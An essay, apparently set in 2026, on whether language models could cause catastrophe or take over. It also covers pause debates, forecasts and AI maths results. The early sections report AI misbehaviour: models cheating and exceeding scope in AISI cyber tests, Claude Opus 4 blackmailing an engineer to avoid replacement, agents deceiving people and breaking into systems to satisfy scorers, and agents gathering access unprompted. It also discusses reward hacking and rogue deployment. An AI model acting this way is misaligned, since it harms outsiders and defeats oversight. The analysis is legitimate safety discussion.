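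The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where it had not prompted any model to cheat. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to The Decoder, every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, much as OpenAI's models did on ordinary tasks. AISI used a language model to detect cheating and treats its figures as minimums because that model may have missed some cases. It also warns that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

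### Tests that invite bad behaviour

The most famous examples of misaligned behaviour come from artificial scenarios, which are the weakest evidence about normal use. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when its replacement supposedly shared its values.

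The story threatens the model and gives it a secret it can use against the person responsible. Human writing contains many plots of this kind, and a model trained on it may simply be continuing one. The 84% therefore measures how Opus 4 responded to this story, not how often it would blackmail people at work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, both companies stressed that artificial stress tests do not necessarily reflect real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

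Anthropic's attempt to recreate its own incidents has the same limitation. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably too high because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated the simulated situation as fake in some way. That is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote much the same during the real incident.

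Artificial tests are more informative when researchers put differently trained models through the same scenario. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring attacked in 38% of runs. Since all the models faced the same scenario, its artificiality cannot easily explain the difference. This is the best support for Bengio's view that rewarding small cheats leads to more serious misconduct.

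Training can also reduce the problem. In some training exercises, Anthropic makes the task impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and a version given more alignment training of this sort averaged about 2.8.

Anthropic had early versions of these exercises, a partial remedy, before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and chose the one without, largely because employees found it much more usable. The evidence that the exercises made the model lazy was weak, and Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

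### Are these the machines that older theories feared?

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models do not fit the classic theory of AI takeover, which rests on two claims. The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence and good goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine might have any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources, deceive opponents and avoid being shut down. In Bostrom's example, a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it eventually turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them.

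The AI Frontiers essay replies that language models have roughly human-like goals because they learned by imitating people, and that they became good at reasoning without becoming maximisers of any kind. It also cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found gaps in the argument that catastrophe is the default outcome but granted that instrumental convergence contains some truth.

Much of what happened in 2026 supports this reply. A single-minded maximiser would not have tried eight times to abandon its task, as the early version of Opus 4.6 did, or refused to join other agents because their conduct was unethical. The reckless models were trying to finish an exercise, which is very different from wanting power, because an agent that breaks into a company to solve a puzzle has no use for the company once it has the answer.

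But the AI Frontiers essay also warned that reasoning models might drift back towards the behaviour in the old theory, because developers train them to get correct answers as well as to imitate people. Training for correct answers resembles the training that gave AlphaZero its strange, inhuman style of play. The warning now looks well judged. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that already had the right answer kept breaking into computers for days to make sure that a scorer would accept it, which is uncomfortably similar to an AI recounting its paperclips.

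An AI could also take over without wanting power, as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. Reckless models have done limited harm so far, partly because their tasks were narrow and came to an end. An agent with the same faults, a much larger task and no fixed stopping point would have more reasons to remove obstacles, including people who wanted to interrupt it.

### METR's second opinion

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk is low.

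One reason to accept that verdict is that the models' abilities are still limited. In some of the incidents in METR's catalogue, agents came close to having what they would need to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they appeared far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Limited ability protects people only until the models improve, and they are improving quickly. Anthropic's newer models reason less selectively and attack less often in its tests, but those tests have a poor record of revealing problems in advance. Anthropic's checks had not revealed misalignment this severe before the incidents, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

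This evidence supports the third premise of the LLM-first view, that people can test claims about language models because the models already exist. Researchers have traced some misbehavior to faulty rewards, reproduced it in a model trained for the purpose, and reduced it with different training. The evidence for an imminent takeover is much weaker, since most of the misbehaving models were taking shortcuts on tasks people had given them. The few agents that began gathering access for a group are the main reason to doubt this assessment, and researchers have had the least time to study them.

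## Is it too early to act on catastrophic risk from language models?

People who agree that no takeover is imminent can still disagree about what to do now. Some would wait for clearer warning signs before taking strong measures. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Still others think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. All of them might call action now premature, but for different reasons, so evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

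### Waiting for warning signs

In 2024 Baum advised governments to monitor LLMs for the abilities an AI takeover would need, and to consider stronger measures only if those abilities began to appear. This was partly because the models of the day fell far short of those abilities, and partly because strong measures can themselves be dangerous. Baum's example is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, for a worldwide moratorium on new LLMs that governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. The United States and China both have major AI developers and nuclear weapons, so enforcing the moratorium could increase the risk of nuclear war. Baum did not object to measures that reduce takeover risk with few drawbacks, or that also help with other problems, as competent AI regulators would.

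Waiting is safe only if warning signs come early enough for people to act on them. Nobody could undo a takeover, and Baum accepted that governments would therefore have to act before one happened. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that there would be plenty of warning. A system that killed everyone would destroy the workforce it depended on, unless mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making could all run without people. Each step towards such an economy would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

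This is a good argument against sudden extinction, and robots' continuing trouble with laundry supports it. It is less convincing about loss of control, because a system that still needed human workers might pay or deceive them. A checkpoint also helps only if somebody can and will stop there. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

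Baum mentioned warning signs including technical milestones, attempts by AI systems to acquire power, and gains in the six abilities. Models have since improved in all six, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gathered access without being told to. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. By any ordinary reading, the signs have appeared. But Baum did not say how large a change should trigger which measure, so anyone who prefers to wait can always say the change is still too small.

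Whether the condition is met therefore depends on the measure. Compulsory testing before release, outside inspection of AI companies and better-sealed test environments meet it, because their burden is small compared with the harm they address and agents have already broken out of tests. A moratorium backed by air strikes does not meet it, because it is at least as likely to start a war as it was in 2024, while METR and Anthropic both judge the present risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low.

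Baum lists halting development until a danger is resolved as a possible response to warning signs, but it is a difficult one. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause its own training. An industry-wide pause would be much harder, because companies and governments lack the technical and legal tools to coordinate one.

The employees' letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause now, only the option of one later. Someone who thinks it is too early to pause can still support this request. The tools will take time to develop, so a government that waits for proof that it needs them will not have them ready when it gets that proof.

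### Will AI spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a more general reason not to rush. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that controlling it requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They intend "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

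Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the separate stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Individuals and firms then decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects to take decades even if the models improve quickly. They also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They present this overall picture as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

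Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so policymakers can worry less about how fast abilities grow and concentrate on how people use them. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and a better design cannot remove them.

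In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that the argument about slow adoption applies to jobs but not to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks, which they call resilience. They would build resilience by, for example, checking orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find weaknesses in the software that schools, hospitals and power grids use.

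Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with "extraordinary" interventions. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restricting access to AI would achieve much. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best models, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most unless governments kept tightening them.

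A few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing models before release could help in this way. The bigger problem for their position is that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, and they themselves describe the government's record on it as underwhelming. Institutions may therefore fail to adapt even though slow adoption gives them time to do so.

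Events have also weakened the claim that risks arise only at deployment. Fortune reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research system. Narayanan and Kapoor could count an internal test as a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins before any customer, court or regulator has seen the model, and few of the delays that slow deployment in a hospital or a bank apply. Much the same is true of automated research, where the company that develops the AI is also its first user.

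In the 2026 Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades, "not months or years". He may be right about most of the economy but wrong about what happens inside a handful of AI companies. His view is a better answer to fears of a gradual takeover, because that could happen only as fast as organisations handed work over to AI. A slow handover would give people more time to notice a loss of control, though they might still continue because each step was profitable.

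### What the forecasts are worth

The best-known opponents of the normal-technology view are the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. The forecasters thought that was the most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

Their forecasts have moved a lot since. At the end of 2025 they pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave earlier forecasts for when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

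The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

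Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's help alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence, because several of the methods use METR's rough estimate or Anthropic's own data.

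A forecast is a judgement about evidence, so it should not count as additional evidence beyond the data behind it. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that the probabilities people attach to advanced AI are personal assessments, not observed frequencies like those from repeated coin tosses. The AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted by several years within 11 months, which shows how sensitive such assessments are.

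But the forecasters changed their minds when the data surprised them, and they published an account of how their own model had failed. Some of their earlier predictions have also held up. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with them about almost everything else, call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 "eerily accurate". They add that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This is a reason to take the group more seriously on when abilities will arrive than on what will happen afterwards.

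Others who follow the same evidence are a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He thinks a plan is equally bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

That advice is sensible even if we don't know which forecast is right. Halving the AI Futures Project's lowest figure still leaves about a one-in-six chance of AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027. That is enough to justify preparations that might take a year or more, but it does not by itself justify an immediate halt, because a very capable system is not necessarily catastrophic. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, but they also argue that companies are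 not on course to make such a system share their aims, and that claim needs separate support.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The third complaint, made in 2023 by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, is that fear of an AI takeover distracts from problems that LLMs already cause. Baum's list of such problems includes misinformation, environmental damage, text that is biased against particular groups, and the exploitation of low-paid workers who help to filter out harmful content. TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* reports a related criticism from the research institute Gebru founded, that frightening stories about AI also advertise it as very powerful. Baum finds it plausible that companies would advertise AI this way, but notes that corporations have usually played down the risks of their products.

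Richards and colleagues make the most practical case against treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept some research into it, but they argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can think about only so many problems. Society spends little on deflecting asteroids, although one could wipe out humanity, because the probability is low and other problems are more urgent. They also argue that limiting the release of models and training data might help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but would make AI less transparent and could strengthen monopolies.

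Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people calculate them. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations gives a number that outweighs any present injustice. They think this reasoning suits AI companies, which can fund research on distant dangers while avoiding responsibility for current ones. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also cite a fellowship it funded, which placed a staff member with a US senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

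The objection to that arithmetic is good, but the case for acting on LLMs does not depend on the arithmetic. A pandemic or a takeover would kill people who are alive now, and the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. The figures on money and staff show that people worried about catastrophe have influence, but not that work on discrimination or labour conditions would otherwise have received the money.

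*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such fears distract the public. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and studied 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

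The items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause such harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics would predict. But this result was only borderline significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

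These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and no evidence about legislatures, which have to divide limited time between bills, whereas survey participants can rate every risk as high. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

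Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" debate about AI in September 2026, as they seem to do about once a year. If so, the public may be more easily distracted than the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But one of the triggers Sinha names, the Hugging Face break-in, was an actual harm. A rule that makes companies secure their tests protects people from reckless agents now and perhaps from dangerous ones later, so the two camps have little reason to disagree about it. They have much more reason to disagree about measures with serious immediate drawbacks, such as limits on the open release of models.

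### The 2023 pause letter in retrospect

All three arguments apply to the most famous call for action. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it (Aguirre 2024, *The Pause Letter*). The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation. According to The Decoder, the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Developers later released many models far stronger than GPT-4.

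The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the outcome three years later as a refutation, since people were still alive and US unemployment was only 4.3%. That outcome counts heavily against anyone who was confident that the next few models would be disastrous, but very little against someone who thought there was a 1% chance of disaster, because that person already thought there was a 99% chance of no disaster.

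The pause looks premature as protection against the models that came immediately after GPT-4. Agents at the time could complete software tasks that took a person a few minutes, and nothing since suggests that the models of late 2023 could have taken over anything. A pause would also have left safety researchers with weaker models to study. Most of what they now know about agents that cheat or break into computers comes from systems built in 2025 and 2026.

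The letter looks better as an attempt to buy time. If a six-month pause had delayed later models by the same amount, companies and governments would now have up to six more months before automated AI research, which some forecasters expect within about a year. The gain would probably have been smaller, since chips and algorithms would have kept improving during the pause. Nobody knows how well people would have used the time. Even without a pause, governments set up institutes to test models, but they did not develop a way to slow the whole industry.

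Premature alarms also make later warnings easier to dismiss. The Internet Governance Project uses the failure of the 2023 warning to cast doubt on Anthropic's June 2026 call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, although the evidence had changed greatly in between. The employees who wrote in July 2026 avoided some of this danger by asking for the means to slow down without claiming that it was time to do so. If the 2023 signatories had asked for that, and governments had agreed, work on those means would have been under way for three years when OpenAI's agents reached the open internet.

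## Will the first AI able to take over be a language model?

The 2023 pause letter makes most sense if the danger will come from larger and better language models. Most people who work on AI safety expect this. A minority thinks that language models will never be able to take over the world, but that a very different kind of AI will. If the minority is right, governments could watch every large language model closely and still miss the system that could take over.

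### The case for continuity

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend the majority view in detail. In their safety plan, they assume that the "current paradigm" will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future, and they examine the evidence for the years up to 2030. They define the current paradigm as one in which developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and keep finding algorithms that use both more efficiently.

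This definition covers much more than language models. One of their examples is the research behind AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves and became superhuman at Go. The only systems they name as outside the paradigm are programs that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human minds. An AI that learned everything by trial and error, without any human text, would fit the definition but would not be a language model. Their evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that dangerous AI will come from large-scale machine learning than for the claim that it will come from LLMs.

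Two developments would prove the assumption wrong. Progress could stall before AI became dangerous, or a new approach could replace the current one.

Shah and colleagues argue against a stall in AI progress. They say that more computation, more data and better algorithms caused most of the progress so far, that all three trends can plausibly continue at their historical rates, and that they will keep making AI more capable. They consider the claim about past progress strongly supported. Between 2010 and 2024, the computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones spread in the 1980s. Meanwhile, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard roughly in half every eight months.

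They also cite scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used in training. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Although each reduction is small, the pattern held while computation grew about a millionfold, and small improvements in prediction have accompanied large improvements in what models can do.

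For the future, Shah and colleagues rely mainly on a 2024 study of whether a developer could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. The study concluded that neither the supply of electricity, chips and data nor the minimum time a network needs to process each batch would prevent this. Training the model would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but wages and other pay make up more than half of the world's economic output, so companies that can automate work have a very large incentive to spend the money.

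The claim that extra resources will keep producing extra ability has the weakest support of the three. Shah and colleagues say it would be surprising if this stopped, but it certainly could. It has not stopped so far, as the rapid growth of METR's time horizon shows.

Shah and colleagues argue against a change of paradigm mostly on economic grounds. They say that the current approach has a long lead in investment and expertise, that its continued success will discourage companies from funding alternatives, and that no alternative shows nearly as much promise. Companies have bought equipment and hired people for one way of building AI, and much of that spending would be wasted if they switched. Shah and colleagues also raise a good objection to their own reasoning. As each new model costs more, companies have a growing incentive to find something cheaper. They still expect the current paradigm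 to attract the vast majority of research spending.

Language models' lead in investment is an advantage only over rivals that also need investment, so it would do little to hold back an algorithm that a small team could run on ordinary hardware. Shah and colleagues accept that their argument is not decisive, because science has gone through many paradigm shifts and they cannot know about everything under development.

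If they were wrong because progress stalled, much of their safety research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also disappear. If a new kind of AI replaced language models instead, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they write that they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

Shah and colleagues set aside the risk that an AI system might revise its basic concepts, and with them its goals, while working on a problem, because current models seem far from able to do this. The models' design lets developers train them on huge amounts of text in parallel, but it limits how many steps of reasoning they can carry out in sequence. Shah and colleagues suggest that the ability may not appear without "significant architectural innovation". They also think that a superintelligence would have to be able to form new concepts as it learned. Critics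 of language models could use these concessions. The paper sees no fundamental reason why AI should stop at human level, but this leaves open whether today's design could lead all the way to superintelligence.

### An algorithm nobody has found yet

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). By his standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Language models can do parts of this, but people have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. Byrnes believes this will remain true whatever data, training or scaffolding developers add.

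Byrnes says in the essay that he won't defend that belief, which leaves a large gap in his case. He does defend the claim that a much better algorithm exists, and his evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it starts with almost no knowledge and learns nearly everything. The instructions for building a brain fit into the rather small human genome, and evolution changed them little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

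Byrnes's view of robots shows how far he is from most other people who expect very powerful AI. They expect future AI systems to do the research needed to write good robot-control software. Byrnes expects the AI to be good at controlling robots already, just as a person operating an unfamiliar machine improves rapidly within hours, without a research project.

Byrnes thinks the two kinds of AI differ mainly in how they learn. In his account, language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early, but it is unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would start with nothing and work its way up, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, but whatever allowed it to reach human understanding would also take it further, with more training and hardly any more research.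 Byrnes also offers evidence that human learning is not mainly imitation. Children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created a new sign language, whereas a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not invent grammar.

He therefore guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence, whereas the scenario in *AI 2027* involves millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the change to take two years at most and perhaps less than a week. He also thinks that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a thousandth of which is about 2 × 10^22.

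An obvious objection is that if such a profitable algorithm existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that nobody had solved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that the answer to a hard problem may look simple once somebody has it.

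That reply is fair, but it shows only that a better algorithm might exist. The brain is good evidence that a machine could learn very differently from a language model, but much weaker evidence that the last stage of research will be short or that one graphics card will be enough, since nobody yet knows how the cortex works.

### Safe because they are limited

Thane Ruthenis reached a similar view in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) by asking why language models seemed harmless. Some researchers had argued that fears of AI takeover were mistaken because nothing inside these models was secretly working towards a goal. Ruthenis agreed with this description of the models, and thought developers could make them a thousand times larger without any risk that they would end the world.

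But Ruthenis did not find this reassuring about AI in general. People can make hidden plans and keep adjusting them until they get what they want. Ruthenis argued that this ability makes people dangerous to one another and is also part of what makes them generally intelligent. An AI without it would be safe, but would never produce "stellar scientific discoveries" or invent new fields by itself. Companies want AI that can do such things, so they would eventually remove the limit, and the safety with it. In the scenario that worried Ruthenis most, an engineer who has good reasons to believe that language models are safe makes what looks like a small improvement and does not notice that the reasons no longer apply.

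A reply under the post objected that a model might be unable to plan seriously while computing a single token, yet plan very well in the text it writes for itself. Such models might be able to replace human researchers while people could still read their plans. The commenter thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would automate research before it could plan without writing its plans out, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. Ruthenis's claim that ability and danger have the same limit therefore depends on where in the system the planning happens.

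### World models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models as a route to human-level AI, although he dismisses most fears of takeover. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed building AI around a "world model", which predicts how the AI's actions would change a situation. The AI would plan by trying out actions in this model and choosing those with the best predicted results. It would learn largely from video and other sensory data, predicting more abstract features, such as where a falling cup will land, rather than every pixel of the next image. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop such systems at his own company.

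One of LeCun's arguments against language models is a calculation. Suppose each token has a probability e of permanently taking an answer off course, and these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, the probability is about 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. The arithmetic is correct, but agents can often repair their mistakes. LeCun is more convincing about the physical world, where better reasoning has not yet made language models good at grasping objects.

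LeCun's proposal also shows that the "current paradigm" could include systems other than language models. His systems would learn from large amounts of data and search for good actions, so Shah and colleagues' assumption could hold even if he is completely right about language models.

### Would a new approach arrive without warning?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered Byrnes in the comments under the essay. He argues that even if superintelligence comes from a completely new approach, that approach would probably arrive gradually, because researchers would build weaker versions first. Developers might combine those early versions with language models. They would probably also start by running them on very large computer clusters, since an inefficient method can be worth using with enough computation. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a far bigger cluster to train a system that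 automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick progress. He writes that somebody could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but researchers took many years to get from that core to today's models. Developers could also train a brain-like system on far more human text than any person could read. That might make the system useful well before it was superhuman, so people would notice it by then.

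Byrnes and Greenblatt read the history of game-playing programs differently. Byrnes stresses how easily AlphaZero went from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs in general took years to go from the level of an ordinary player to that of a champion. From the records of a related program, AlphaGo Zero, he estimates that a tenfold increase in computation improved play by two to four standard deviations (a measure of how much human players differ from one another). Going from a skilled human to far beyond the world champion, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take about 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI approaching the level of top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of the same size would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

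Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He argues that progress will be slow only if something keeps holding it back, and he cannot see what would do so once an AI was already doing impressive work. Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency would. The first systems to match top experts might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would need time to close that gap.

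Byrnes also doubts that imitation would help a brain-like AI. A person who hears a remark that makes no sense usually asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation. He thinks this kind of copying would get a new system only as far as existing language models. Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps that are each useful, the brain's method probably has many parts that would help a little by themselves. A third replied that someone who copies a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that moves until the last piece is in place.

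Greenblatt is probably right about what usually happens, since most new technologies start out worse than the ones they replace and improve in use. But the data centres built for language models make his expectation less reliable, as he partly acknowledges. If Byrnes is right that an efficient system needs about 2 × 10^22 operations, a version a thousand times less efficient would need about as many as GPT-4 did, and many companies could supply that immediately. How much warning there is therefore depends heavily on how much computation the brain's way of learning requires, which nobody can measure until someone has reproduced that way of learning.

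### The mathematical results of 2026

Ruthenis's forecast about scientific discovery is the easiest of these predictions to test. Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because a computer or another mathematician can check whether a proof is correct.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge in February that gave entrants a week to get AI models to solve ten research questions. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human involvement.

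In May, an internal OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős raised in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best, and in those the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that does better by a margin that grows as a power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and OpenAI describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model. A language model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

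By August, such results were becoming cheap. OpenAI gave an internal version of Astra ten problems whose main question mathematicians had made no progress on for at least a decade, and the model solved each for under $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, so these results are poor evidence of how often the model succeeds, though they are impressive evidence of what it can do.

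The same month, Anthropic published a new result related to the distribution of prime numbers. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* identifies the system behind it as an unreleased research version of the large language model Claude. Anthropic says it had asked the model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that the model failed but found the other result along the way. The model then offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. This is a better example of independent discovery than most of the others, because nobody had asked for the result.

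The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to develop a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

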